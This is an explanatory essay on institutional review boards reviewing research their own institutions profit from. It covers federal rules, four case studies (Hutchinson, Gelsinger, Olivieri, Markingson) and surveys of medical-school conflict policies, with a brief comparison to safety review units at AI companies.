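# Whether In-House Ethics Review Stays Independent When the Institution Profits from What It Reviews

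## What institutional review is and how the reviewer came to have a stake

In the United States, researchers usually need approval from an institutional review board, or IRB, before they start a federally funded study on human participants. The board's job is to protect those participants. Many universities, medical schools and teaching hospitals run their own boards. Many of these institutions also own patents on the drugs and devices that their researchers test, and they license those patents to companies. A board may therefore have to judge a trial whose success would earn money for the institution that appointed it.

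### The board and its powers

Federal departments that fund research on people share one text, the Common Rule. *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a reference copy from the Department of Health and Human Services, requires an institutional review board (IRB) to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. They must include at least one scientist, at least one non-scientist, and at least one person with no affiliation with the institution, either personally or through immediate family. The rule doesn't give anyone outside the institution the task of choosing the members. In practice, the institution appoints them, houses the board, pays its staff, and can dissolve it, so the review is in-house. The alternative is an independent IRB, a board outside the institutions that conduct research, usually a company that the sponsor or the research site pays.

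Requiring an unaffiliated member does less to offset the institution's influence than it seems to. A board can meet when more than half its members are present, and a majority of those present decides. A non-scientist must attend, but the unaffiliated member need not, unless one person fills both roles. A five-member board can therefore approve a study with three members present and two votes in favour, and all three may be employees of the institution.

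On paper, the board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. It can also send someone to observe researchers obtaining participants' consent. It reviews ongoing studies at least once a year, with exceptions for low-risk research and studies that have reached data analysis, and it can suspend or end its approval. Before approving a study, the members must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce, and that participants will give informed consent.

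Management cannot overrule a board's refusal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials may block research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. The Food and Drug Administration's regulations contain the same two-sentence provision, which was still in place in June 2026 according to *Review by institution* in the eCFR, the government's online edition. The provision protects the board's refusal, but not its members' seats or its budget.

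A board member with a conflicting interest in a project may supply information about it but may take no other part in the review. This works well enough for personal interests, such as shares in the sponsor, but the rule does not cover the interests of the member's employer. If it did, nearly the whole board would have to withdraw whenever the university had a stake in a trial. Boards also have instructions to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so they weigh harm to participants but not harm to people whom the resulting product may reach later.

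### How universities came to own what they test

Before 1980, the federal government held the patents from the basic research it funded, and companies licensed very few of them, according to the National Academies' *Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities patent federally funded inventions, license them to companies and keep the fees and royalties. Universities generally share that income with the inventors. Their technology transfer offices handle the patents and licences.

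Accounts of the Act differ on how much choice it leaves. A training course on the website of the Office of Research Integrity, the federal office concerned with research misconduct, describes patenting as required. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) describes it as permitted. *Conflicts of Interest in Human Subjects Research*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by two participants in the universities' own work on conflict policy, describes a right to patent and a duty to promote commercial use.

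That last reading fits a recent dispute. Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in an August 2025 letter to Harvard, accused the university of failing, among other things, to take "effective steps to achieve practical application" of its inventions. A university that takes title to a drug candidate therefore also takes on an obligation to get it into use, which requires trials in people. Lutnick suggested that the department might take over Harvard's patents or license them to others, and a federal funding call that September warned that awardees might have to share revenue with the government. Physics Today noted that a revenue-sharing policy would seemingly violate the Act. If such a policy survived, the government would hold a stake in inventions whose testing it regulates.

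An institution can gain in several ways. It receives royalties only once a product sells. Milestone payments come sooner, because the company that holds the licence pays an agreed sum when the product reaches a given stage, which may be a stage of the trial itself. Institutions also commonly hold shares when the licensee is a start-up. A 2003 review by Bekelman and colleagues, cited in the Office of Research Integrity's course, found that about two thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored research at those same institutions. Beyond the licence, a company may pay for further studies on campus or endow a professorship. The institution can also gain prestige. According to the course, high-risk, groundbreaking studies attract public attention, which puts pressure on boards to approve them.

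Suppose a university patents a heart drug and licenses it to a small company for shares, a payment when the first patient enrols, and a royalty on sales. The company then sponsors a trial at the university's hospital, and the university's IRB reviews it. Approval brings the enrolment payment closer and probably raises the value of the shares. A refusal, or a demand for a slower and safer design, would delay both. The university has this stake in the decision even if no board member has a personal financial interest.

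In a 2006 survey of 190 institutions, the Association of University Technology Managers counted 12,672 active licences and 553 new start-ups, but it did not report what financial stakes the institutions had in those companies. The Institute of Medicine cites a 2008 Congressional Research Service report that found that patents typically bring in a small percentage of what universities spend on research and development, and that most of the significant income comes from single "blockbuster" patents. Licensing income therefore gives a university little reason to try to influence most reviews. Any pressure is likely to fall on reviews of the few inventions that look as if they might pay off, and those will often be new treatments with uncertain risks.

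The Act was only one cause of these changes. The National Academies note that some scholars also credit advances in biomedical science and a broadening of what inventors could patent. In 1980, the year the Act passed, the Supreme Court held that a genetically engineered bacterium was patentable.

### Institutional and individual conflicts of interest

An individual conflict of interest belongs to one person, such as an investigator who owns shares in the company sponsoring the trial. An institutional conflict of interest arises when the finances of an institution, or of its senior officials, could affect how it conducts, reviews or oversees research. The Institute of Medicine defines conflicts by the risk of undue influence rather than by actual bias or misconduct, so a university can have a serious conflict and still review a trial properly.

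Officials' private holdings count as both personal and institutional conflicts of interest. A dean who owns a large block of shares in a device company has a personal conflict. Because the dean also allocates laboratory space and decides on promotions, the holding can influence the institution's choices, so the committee treats it as an institutional conflict too.

The main difference is who can deal with the conflict. When an investigator has one, the university usually has several layers of more senior people who gain nothing from the shares and can order the investigator to sell them or step aside. When the university itself has the conflict, the reputation and tenure of those senior people may depend on its financial health. The committee concluded that no decision maker inside the university is fully free of the conflict and that a fully independent process for assessing it is impossible.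 It recommended giving the task to the board of trustees, the body furthest from daily financial pressure, with at least one outsider on the trustees' conflicts committee. It had no evidence that this works better, because it had found no systematic research on institutional conflicts or on the effects of policies to manage them.

The committee thought institutional money was dangerous partly because it often serves good ends. Licence income goes back into laboratories, teaching and patient care rather than to individuals, which is a reasonable argument for worrying about it less than personal money. But an official who would be ashamed to favour a study for private gain can favour it for the university's sake with a clear conscience. The public may be more forgiving for the same reason, as Emanuel and Steiner argued in 1995.

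### The gap in the federal rules

Attention to institutional conflicts grew after Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, but the federal rules already in place covered only individuals. A 1995 regulation governed research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* gives its aim as research free of bias from "any conflicting financial interest of an Investigator". Investigators disclosed their interests to the university, which managed or eliminated the conflicts it found. Nobody had to disclose the university's own interests, which the government left out deliberately, according to the Institute of Medicine.

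Under the 1995 definitions, investigators also did not have to disclose royalties from their own institution, according to HHS's *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011). An inventor's share of licence income normally comes through the university, so the regulation did not cover some of the income that the Bayh-Dole Act had made possible, even where an individual received it.

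In November 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, urged HHS to issue guidance or regulations on institutional conflicts. HHS issued guidance in 2004 that suggests questions for institutions, investigators and IRBs to consider. Between 2001 and 2008 the university associations published voluntary recommendations for their members. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine's committee asked NIH to require institutions to report their own conflicts and what they had done about them.

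HHS rewrote the regulation in 2011. It lowered the general disclosure threshold from $10,000 to $5,000 and required training for investigators, but it did not extend the rule to institutions. Mondaq's *HHS Issues Long Awaited Final Rule*, a legal commentary, reported at the time that HHS had instead promised "to consider the issue". Thin evidence cannot fully explain the omission, because HHS's reasons for regulating investigators despite thin evidence would also have covered institutions. When some commenters objected that research had not shown that investigators' conflicts damaged federally funded studies, HHS replied that it understood the limits of the research and that the rule was meant to prevent bias, not to react to proof of it.

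The gap remained in 2026. NIH's *Financial Conflict of Interest* page, updated on June 30, defines a financial conflict as an investigator's interest that could directly and significantly affect the research, and leaves the institution's own officials to judge whether an interest meets that definition. The newest federal rule, the Department of Energy's *Financial Assistance Regulations* (2026), took effect on August 17. Its requirements on "organizational" conflicts of interest cover buying goods or services from a parent company, affiliate or subsidiary, but not a university's ownership of the patent under study.

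The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research* notes that the Common Rule still gives IRBs the potential to examine how financial conflicts affect a particular study. However, the rule's approval criteria do not include what the institution stands to earn, and a board can consider a licence only if it knows the licence exists.

### Four tests of whether review survives

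A conflict of interest is a risk, so finding one does not settle whether the review was any good. For that, four things have to be true:

1. The reviewers see the relevant facts.
2. They can refuse.
3. They do refuse when they should.
4. The refusal holds against management.

Reviewers need to know the dangers of a study and the institution's stake in it, which can be hard to establish. The Institute of Medicine warned that in a large university there may be no person or office that knows all the institution's financial interests, because different offices handle technology transfer, investments, purchasing and gifts.

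The power to refuse is the easiest thing to check because it is set out in written rules, and the Common Rule plainly grants it. It is much harder to tell whether reviewers use that power properly. A board that rejects almost nothing may be timid, may have fixed the bad proposals by demanding changes, or may have received few bad proposals. Telling these apart requires an independent standard for which studies deserved refusal. The records are also poor. A board has to give the investigator and the institution written reasons for a refusal. The Common Rule also requires prompt reports to the government of unanticipated problems that put people at risk, serious or continuing noncompliance, and any approval that the board suspends or ends, but not of refusals to approve new studies.

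Federal law bars an institution's officials from approving a study its board has turned down, but not from replacing the board's chair, cutting its staff or sending the next study to a different board. Even if a refusal stands, the members may learn not to issue another.

The same questions arise in companies that develop AI. Several have a safety review unit, a team or committee that assesses a model's risks before training, internal use or release. The company employs these reviewers and earns money when the model is released. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because an IRB protects identifiable people who have agreed to take part in a study and leaves long-range effects aside, while a safety review unit has to consider harm to people who never gave consent. But both kinds of reviewer depend in much the same way on the institution they review, and researchers have studied this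 dependence in medicine for decades longer. The medical evidence consists of investigations of particular cases, surveys and interviews, comparisons between boards, and controlled experiments on people who judge the work of whoever pays them. There is less evidence about AI companies, and much of it comes from the companies themselves or from evaluators under contract to them.

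## Cases in which universities reviewed research they stood to profit from

Journalists, courts and official investigators have examined four troubled trials closely enough to establish who knew about the money and what the review board did. In two of them, at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle and the University of Pennsylvania, the reviewing institution held shares in a company with rights to what it was testing. Fred Hutchinson was an independent centre, but its doctors often taught at the University of Washington. In the other two, at a Toronto children's hospital and the University of Minnesota, a drug company sponsored the research.

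### Protocol 126 at the Fred Hutchinson center

In the early 1980s, doctors treated some leukaemias by destroying the patient's bone marrow and replacing it with a donor's. T-cells, which are immune cells in the donated marrow, sometimes attack the recipient's body, causing graft-versus-host disease. Protocol 126 aimed to prevent this by treating the marrow with antibodies that kill T-cells. *Wright v. Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center* (Lin and Liang, 2004) describes the disease as a major cause of death among transplant patients. The patients in this trial faced less danger from it than most, because they had sibling donors with matching tissue. In such patients the disease was fatal about 5 to 10 per cent of the time, according to The Seattle Times' *Patients never knew the full dangers of clinical trials* (2001).

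Genetic Systems, a start-up that planned to sell antibodies, formed in November 1980. Within two months it had issued stock at a penny a share to the three doctors behind the trial. John Hansen, who became the company's medical director, received 250,000 shares. E. Donnall Thomas, the centre's co-founder and clinical director, received 100,000, and Paul Martin, a young oncologist, received 10,000. In March 1981 the centre gave the company exclusive rights to 37 antibodies for 20 years in return for 50,000 shares, at least $125,000 in research funding, and up to 20 per cent of royalties or 8 per cent of net sales. The trial eventually used eight antibodies, three of which were licensed to the company. After the company went public, the centre's shares were worth $175,000.

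The centre's Human Subjects Review Committee had 11 members, most of them employees. It first considered the trial on January 20, 1981, and refused it. Members wanted more animal research. They objected that the trial would enrol some of the healthiest patients, including people in remission who had a 60 per cent chance of lifetime cancer-free survival after a standard transplant. Some feared that removing T-cells would stop the new marrow from taking hold. The draft consent form made a second transplant sound like a simple remedy if this happened, although about 95 per cent of second transplants were fatal.

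The researchers reduced the drugs' killing power and applied again. On April 21 a review team under a different head approved the trial. The minutes contain no reason for the approval, and Michael Kennedy, a member who had objected in January, said the researchers never addressed the committee's concerns. The share deal came between the refusal and the approval, which looks bad, but the committee did not know about the centre's stake or the doctors' shares, so the deal cannot have swayed its members directly. Any influence would have had to come through the senior people who wanted the trial.

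The antibodies had little effect on their own, so in 1983 the researchers asked to add enzymes that made them deadlier to T-cells, and to enrol more and healthier patients. Robert Bruce, a cardiologist on the committee, warned that another study had linked one of the antibodies to unexpected new cancers. He wanted strict criteria for stopping the trial and a warning in the consent form. The committee approved the new stage in May, and the consent form did not change.

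That September the centre appointed new members to its committee and merged it with a neighbouring hospital's. The new chair, Henry Kaplan, had heard rumours that the researchers had financial interests, and he asked Thomas what checks existed. Thomas denied any conflict and wrote that members had "an obligation to assist us and not impede our research". Kaplan concluded that the board had no power to investigate. Six weeks later he asked the centre's president, Robert Day, to convene an independent panel. Day refused, saying it would cost too much and reveal secrets to competitors. Kaplan also sought advice from NIH but got no help.

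Another member, John Pesando, said that the board wanted outsiders because it did not expect to hold out for long against the people who set its members' pay and decided their careers. The centre did not renew his contract in 1987, which he blamed on his clashes with Thomas. Rainer Storb, a co-founder who had also opposed the trial, told Wilson and Heath that Pesando guarded his data and brought in no grants (*He saw the tests as a violation of 'trusting, desperate human beings'*, 2001). Both explanations could be true, which is part of why it is hard to protect reviewers whose regular jobs depend on the people they review.

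In 1983 the centre's directors adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that barred staff from research in which they had an economic interest, but nobody enforced it against Protocol 126, and Hansen and Martin said nobody had told them about it. The trial ran until 1993. Of its 85 patients, 84 died, according to The Seattle Times' *Trial to open in deaths of cancer patients at Hutch* (2004). That figure overstates the harm, since many leukaemia patients also died after standard transplants. The newspaper estimated in 2001 that the experiment directly caused at least 20 deaths.

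Pesando's letters eventually led the federal Office for Protection from Research Risks to open an investigation in 1993. Its investigator, Kamal Mittal, wanted to ask whether the board had felt strong-armed and whether the doctors had violated the conflict policy. Beside the second question, he wrote that the answer appeared to be yes. Mittal then moved to another job. A colleague wrote the report in 1995 from a file supplied mostly by the centre, without interviewing any board members. The office called the complaint unsubstantiated and blamed the board for failing to stop the study. A Washington state commission interviewed Kaplan and Pesando, but it closed the case in January 1998 after the physician leading the inquiry left.

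The centre always denied wrongdoing. Day told the federal office that a successful trial would not have benefited Genetic Systems, and Hansen and Martin said the company was developing products to diagnose disease, not treat it. But the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission included plans to use antibodies against cancer.

The families of five patients sued. The centre says the judge dismissed all claims of fraud and conflict of interest before the trial. *Uninformed Consent*, by The Seattle Times, reports that in April 2004, after eight weeks of testimony, the jury rejected the claims over four of the deaths but found the centre negligent in the fifth, David Yingling's. According to the centre, the jury also found that all the patients had been properly advised of the risks, and awarded Yingling's family about $1 million because laboratory processing had damaged the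 marrow. The verdict counts against the newspaper's account of consent, but it does not settle whether money affected the review, because the jury never had to decide that. The centre wrote stricter conflict-of-interest rules in 2002, according to Health Care Renewal (2005), a blog on health-care ethics, and federal officials later reviewed the case again.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the University of Pennsylvania

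At Pennsylvania, officials examined the conflict before the trial began. James Wilson, a leading gene-transfer researcher, helped found the company Genovo in 1992, and the university recruited him the next year to direct its Institute for Human Gene Therapy. Genovo held the rights to market his discoveries. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, by 1999 Wilson and his immediate family held 30 per cent of the company and the university held 3.2 per cent, while Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. The National Academies put the company's contribution at $25 million, probably confusing it with the institute's whole annual budget, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) also puts at $25 million. In the late 1990s, the head of the university's technology transfer office told the Inquirer, "we're looking for some home runs".

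In December 1994 the technology transfer office asked the medical school's conflict-of-interest committee to review Wilson's position. Members asked how he could make unconflicted decisions about research whose outcome affected his own finances, and they worried that his roles would distort how the medical school allocated resources. The draft minutes of a February 1995 meeting include a question, omitted from the final minutes, about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died.

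The committee let Wilson keep his shares but recommended making them nonvoting and keeping him off Genovo's scientific advisory board. These measures reduced his control over the company but left both him and the university with a financial reason to want the research to succeed.

The trial tested a gene-carrying virus in adults with mild ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the body. It was a safety study with rising doses, so the researchers did not expect participants to benefit. The university's IRB, the board of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee all approved it. The advisory committee voted 12 to 1, with four abstentions, after some members questioned enrolling people with mild disease and infusing the virus directly into the liver's blood supply.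 The researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. They later returned to infusing the liver directly at the FDA's request, but nobody informed the advisory committee.

The university's IRB had notice of a financial stake through the consent form, which told participants that the university, Wilson and Genovo had "a financial interest in a successful outcome". This disclosure was highly unusual then, but it gave no amounts.

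Gelsinger, who was 18, received the highest dose on September 13, 1999, and died four days later of a massive immune reaction. Investigators found that his liver function on the day of the infusion was too poor for him to qualify. Earlier participants had developed liver toxicity severe enough that the protocol required a pause, but the researchers neither paused the study nor immediately told the FDA. The consent process did not disclose that monkeys had died after higher doses. The FDA also accused Wilson of failing to give the IRB accurate safety reports or a complete account of changes to the research. If so, the IRB lacked some of the facts it most needed.

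The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen the death from the scientific information available at the time. There was some support for this, since monkeys given Gelsinger's dose had suffered only minor liver damage. Wilson denied that the prospect of financial gain had influenced any clinical decisions and contested many of the FDA's allegations. He also said that the university's bioethicists and families of affected children had recommended enrolling adults, who could consent for themselves.

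The FDA and the NIH committee also approved the trial, and neither held shares in Genovo, so the university's stake is a weak explanation for its own board's approval. The stake could have mattered more during the trial, when someone had to decide whether a bad liver test should halt it, but no investigation established that it did.

In January 2000 the FDA closed all the institute's clinical trials. The university's president appointed an outside panel led by William Danforth, a former chancellor of Washington University in St. Louis. The panel said that shares held by an investigator or the university "may be ill advised" in clinical trials, even if they had no practical effect. A separate internal committee urged the IRB to make investigators disclose on their applications any interest they or their families had in the product. That proposal did not cover the university's own interests.

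The university ended the institute's clinical work that May and reformed its boards. The Scientist's *Penn Restructures Gene Therapy Institute* reported plans for a special gene therapy IRB, and for a contract research firm to review every current trial that had no external sponsor. In August 2000 another company, Targeted Genetics, agreed to buy Genovo for stock. Wilson's share was worth about $13.5 million at the time and the university's about $1.4 million, but the stock then fell sharply. In 2003 the university barred clinical investigators from holding significant financial interests in what they tested, with exceptions for "compelling circumstances".

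Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled within two months on undisclosed terms. The Department of Justice brought its own case, alleging false statements to NIH, the FDA and the IRBs. In 2005 the university agreed to pay $517,496 without accepting the allegations. By then the office that staffs its IRBs had grown from 5 full-time employees to 23, which suggests that supervision of some 3,900 research protocols had been thin.

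### Nancy Olivieri, Apotex and the Toronto hospital

Nancy Olivieri was a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and taught at the University of Toronto. She studied deferiprone, a drug for people with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. Patients need regular transfusions, which overload the body with iron, and the drug removes the excess. In 1993 she and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract for a trial sponsored by Apotex, a Canadian drug company. The contract let Apotex control disclosure of the results for a year after the trial ended.

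The most detailed account of what followed is the 2001 report of an inquiry by Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie. The Canadian Association of University Teachers, which commissioned the inquiry, represents academic staff and so had its own reasons to defend a professor against a company, but the inquiry published its documentary evidence at length.

In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. She reported this to the hospital's research ethics board, the Canadian counterpart of an IRB, and its chair directed her to change the information given to patients. Apotex disputed her reading of the data. On May 24 it ended the trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed her concerns. She informed her patients anyway. Early in 1997 she identified what she believed was a second risk, worsening liver scarring, and disclosed it despite further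 legal warnings.

The board had received the relevant facts and acted on them, but it could do little for Olivieri, who carried out its instruction. Thompson, Baird and Downie found that neither the hospital nor the university had given her effective support against Apotex. The university was discussing a multimillion-dollar donation from the company at the time. In 1999 its president, Robert Prichard, lobbied the federal government against drug patent rules that would have hurt Apotex, and he later apologised.

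In 1998 the hospital commissioned its own review from Arnold Naimark, a former president of the University of Manitoba, who faulted Olivieri for not reporting the liver risk to the ethics board. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders, then reached an agreement with her later that month after eminent scientists from abroad intervened. The 2001 inquiry rejected the charge against her and concluded that Naimark had relied on incorrect testimony. Koren, who had opposed her in the dispute, turned out to have sent anonymous letters attacking her and her supporters, and the hospital and the university disciplined him.

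Apotex always maintained that deferiprone was safe and effective and that Olivieri had misread her results. Regulators gave this position some support when the European Union authorised the drug in 1999 and the FDA approved it in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate. The ethical question does not depend on who was right about the drug, because participants should hear about a risk that the investigator has reasonable grounds to suspect, even if later research dispels it. In 2001 the university and its affiliated hospitals agreed to stop accepting contract clauses that could prevent researchers from warning participants.

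### Dan Markingson and the University of Minnesota

In 2003, a psychiatric patient named Dan Markingson entered CAFE, a study comparing three antipsychotic drugs already on the market. AstraZeneca, which made one of the drugs, paid for the study. Markingson enrolled one day after a court ordered him into treatment. He faced commitment to a state hospital if he did not cooperate with his psychiatrist, Stephen Olson, who was also the study's lead investigator at the university.

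AstraZeneca's payments to the university depended on how many participants Olson enrolled and kept in the study, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Protections for Human Subjects in Research Studies at the University of Minnesota* (2016). The head of the psychiatry department, Charles Schulz, was a co-investigator and had received significant consulting fees from the company. Markingson's mother, Mary Weiss, wrote and called to say her son was not well, and once asked the study coordinator whether they had to wait until he killed himself. He died by suicide in 2004.

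The university's IRB then reviewed the death. It did not read Markingson's medical records or examine information about the suicide, and it sought information only from Olson. A former chair of the board later told the auditor that its general approach was to "really trust your investigators".

For a decade the university treated the matter as closed. The FDA had inspected the site in 2005, and the state's mental health ombudsman had looked into the case. A court had released the university from Weiss's lawsuit, and Olson had settled. *A Clinical Trial and Suicide Leave Many Questions*, a critic's article in Scientific American, pointed out that the FDA inspector had worked without much of the evidence that emerged later and had cited the IRB's own review, which noted no irregularities. The outside inspection was thus supported in part by an in-house review. The same critic's *Minnesota Attorney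 General Confirms They Did Not Exonerate UMN in Markingson Death*, also in Scientific American, dealt with the state's part. KSL's *Audit* reported that Olson told legislators Markingson knew he had other options and "wanted to be in the study".

In December 2013 the university's Faculty Senate asked for an outside evaluation of current practice. The university paid for it through the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs, which also accredits the university but only chose the reviewers and handled logistics. When the report was ready, the university submitted eleven items for correction or comment. In *A Prefatory Note on the Final Report*, published in front of the report, Donahue, Frumin, Rachlin and colleagues (2015) replied to these items and conceded several errors of detail, but kept their conclusions. The university then blacked out private data on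 three pages, citing state law.

The reviewers found the board short of time and expertise. The medical panels had one psychiatrist, although the psychiatry department had submitted 85 protocols. In the first seven months of 2014, he attended 4 of the 26 meetings that considered new studies, and the board called in no other expert. At three meetings that year, members spent an average of three to five minutes renewing each approval. Most of the meeting minutes included little about risks and benefits, and the changes members required were mostly administrative, such as spelling corrections.

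Staff also told Donahue and colleagues that a few psychiatry researchers were untrustworthy and created a "culture of fear" around efforts to protect participants. The team's evidence comes from 2011 to 2014, so it cannot establish how the board worked when Markingson enrolled.

In March 2015, the state's legislative auditor, James Nobles, reported that Olson had recruited Markingson when Markingson was "extraordinarily vulnerable", and questioned whether his consent was valid. Nobles also concluded that university leaders had made misleading statements about the earlier reviews. He said nobody could know whether the study had contributed to the suicide. He urged the university to suspend new psychiatric drug trials, according to the Star Tribune's *Legislative auditor says U should suspend psychiatric drug trials* (2015). He also wanted the state ombudsman to oversee such research. *U of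 Minnesota fights bill giving state oversight of psych research* reported that the university resisted a bill to require this.

In 2009 the legislature restricted enrolling people under commitment orders in psychiatric drug trials. After the 2015 reports the university planned to spend about $5.5 million, plus $2.4 million a year, on reform. It banned recruiting patients on emergency psychiatric holds, planned to double the number of medical review panels and pay their members, and set up a compliance office to take over some investigations from the IRB. The psychiatry faculty adopted a policy that someone other than the treating doctor should obtain consent. The university also sent 12 psychiatry studies to a private board, which recommended ending one that the university's IRB had approved.

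The University of Minnesota was slower to change its rules on financial conflicts of interest. A proposed ban on researchers taking consulting fees from a company while running its study had to go through the Faculty Senate, then stalled when a union petition froze employment conditions. The university reported that by the end of 2016 it had nearly finished carrying out the reviewers' 63 recommendations.

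### Failures of information, authority and will

Judged by the four tests from the previous section, the boards failed in different places.

| Case | Did the board see the relevant facts? | Could it refuse? | Did it refuse when it should have? | Did the refusal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | No. It did not know of the shares or the licence | On paper. Its chair believed he could not investigate | Once, then it approved a revised version | For three months. The president later refused an outside panel |
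| Pennsylvania | In part. It had notice of a stake, but safety reports were inaccurate | Yes | It did not refuse, and whether it should have is disputed | Untested |
| Toronto | Yes, from Olivieri | Yes | Yes. Its chair required a warning to patients | Patients got the warning, but the sponsor ended the trials and the hospital did not protect Olivieri |
| Minnesota | No. It asked only the investigator | Yes | It accepted his account of the death | Untested |

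The board's lack of information did the most damage at Pennsylvania. If it had seen the liver results and the monkey deaths together, it might well have paused the trial. The fairly obvious remedy is to set rules on what investigators must send the board and to have someone check that they have sent it. Disclosing the university's shares would have done less, since the board already knew the university held some.

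At the Hutchinson center, the board's members lacked both information and practical authority. When they asked about the financial ties they suspected, the clinical director denied them. Federal rules allowed the board to suspend the trial until it had a proper answer, but the board had no confidence that it could use that power against a founder of the institution. Toronto's board was in a better position because Olivieri brought it the facts and its chair acted. The weakness there was among the hospital and university leaders above the board, who left her to face the company's lawyers.

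The review board at Minnesota seems to have lacked the will to investigate. Nobody lied to it about Markingson's records or prevented it from asking for them. But lack of will is hard to separate from workload, and the members of its medical panels were unpaid and overworked. The university decides how many members to recruit and whether to pay them. A university can weaken its reviewers by underfunding them, without anyone asking for a favourable decision, and this would probably also affect studies in which it had no stake.

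### How sponsorship differs from ownership

A university that owns shares or royalties in a treatment gains most if the treatment succeeds, so it has reason to want favourable results, and to want the trial to continue until it gets them. Under a contract like AstraZeneca's, a university earns money for each participant it enrols and keeps, whichever drug performs best. This creates a temptation to recruit people who should not be in the study and to keep them there when they are doing badly, which is very close to what Weiss complained about.

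The Toronto case involved a different kind of interest, because the hospital owned no share of deferiprone and the university's largest prospective gain was a gift unconnected to any single trial. A sponsor can put pressure on an institution if it is able to withdraw a gift, end a trial or sue, whereas with a licence the pressure comes from inside the institution, where the technology transfer office and the clinical director may want the same thing.

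Toronto and Minnesota are therefore weaker evidence about universities that review their own inventions. They are still relevant to how boards cope with a powerful interest in general, and sponsorship is the more common situation, since most biomedical research in the United States has commercial funding, according to the Institute of Medicine. Sending a study to another board removes a university's shares from the review, but not the sponsor's money if the sponsor pays the new board.

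### Why the cases cannot give a rate

People know about these trials because something went badly wrong. The Institute of Medicine's committee observed that most reports of institutional conflicts concern prominent and usually egregious misconduct. Pennsylvania had about 3,900 active protocols in 2000, and Minnesota had 4,410 that needed continuing oversight in 2014. Nobody has counted how many of these protocols involved an institutional stake, or how many of those went well, so we can't tell from four bad outcomes how often a stake harms review.

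These cases also lack a proper comparison group, and the rough comparisons available suggest that money was not the main cause. After Gelsinger's death, NIH reminded gene-transfer researchers to report serious adverse events, and it soon received nearly 700 reports, some describing deaths that had happened before his. Poor reporting was common across the field, so Pennsylvania's 3.2 per cent stake in Genovo cannot be the main reason for it. Minnesota's three-minute renewals likewise covered all kinds of medical research, regardless of who funded it.

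Motive is even harder to establish. The Hutchinson doctors said that money had not affected them, and the claims of conflict never reached the jury. Pennsylvania settled twice without admitting fault. The legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2009) notes in *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* that there is no public court record of the mistakes in the Gelsinger trial. Ambition and loyalty would also explain much of what happened. Storb thought that the Hutchinson researchers feared "being left behind" other centres, and that fear could have driven Protocol 126 even if no one had held shares.

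This selection may also omit cases that never became public. Seriously ill patients often die in trials, so a death that a board might have prevented can look like any other. Protocol 126 became public because Pesando wrote letters for most of a decade and reporters used a freedom of information request to obtain minutes that the centre had refused to release.

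## What surveys and interviews of medical schools and review boards found

Surveys can show how common industry ties and conflict policies are, which the four cases could not. Between 2005 and 2014, researchers surveyed deans, department chairs and review board members across the United States about industry money and the rules for handling it. Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, worked on most of these surveys. Other researchers interviewed board leaders and university administrators about what happens when a colleague or the institution stands to gain.

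### Policies on the institution's own money

In 2001 the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended ways for medical schools to handle institutional conflicts of interest. Susan Ehringhaus, a lawyer at the association, later worked with Campbell and others to survey how many schools had adopted such policies. Between February and December 2006 they surveyed the deans of all 125 accredited MD-granting schools, and 86 (69 per cent) replied. According to Medical Xpress' *Gaps exist for adopting conflicts of interest policies among medical schools* (2008), 30 schools, or 38 per cent of those that answered the question, had a policy covering the institution's own financial interests. Another 29 were working on one, and 20 were not or did not know.

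The schools had done more to regulate individuals' financial interests than their own. Policies covered the interests of senior officials at 71 per cent of schools, governing board members at 66 per cent, and IRB members at 81 per cent. Many schools therefore had rules about a board member's shares in a sponsor but none about the school's own shares. Federal regulation likewise covered individuals' interests but not institutions'.

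Ehringhaus and colleagues also found that schools did not consistently tell their IRBs about potential institutional conflicts in the studies under review. This matters more for review than the 38 per cent figure, because a board that isn't told about a conflict is in the position of the Hutchinson committee, even if its school has a good written policy. Schools did better on separating duties, at least on paper. Scientific American's *U.S. Medical Schools Still Vulnerable to Financial Conflicts of Interest* reported that 74 schools said no single person both supervised research and approved financial investments.

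The 38 per cent figure covers only the 79 schools that replied. The true share could be anywhere from 24 per cent, if none of the other 46 had a policy, to 61 per cent, if all of them did. I would guess it was in the lower half of that range, because a dean with a policy to report has more reason to return the form, but I can't confirm this from the survey.

The survey did not establish why so many schools lacked a policy. According to KFF Health News' *38% of U.S. Medical Schools Have Policies To Prevent Conflicts of Interest*, Campbell told Reuters that the slow uptake surprised him and that the study had not determined whether schools were protecting their income from drug and device companies. A more innocent possible explanation is that policies take time to set up. The researchers acknowledged that a working policy needs linked databases and the cooperation of faculty, officials and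 the governing board.

### Why later counts do not show a trend

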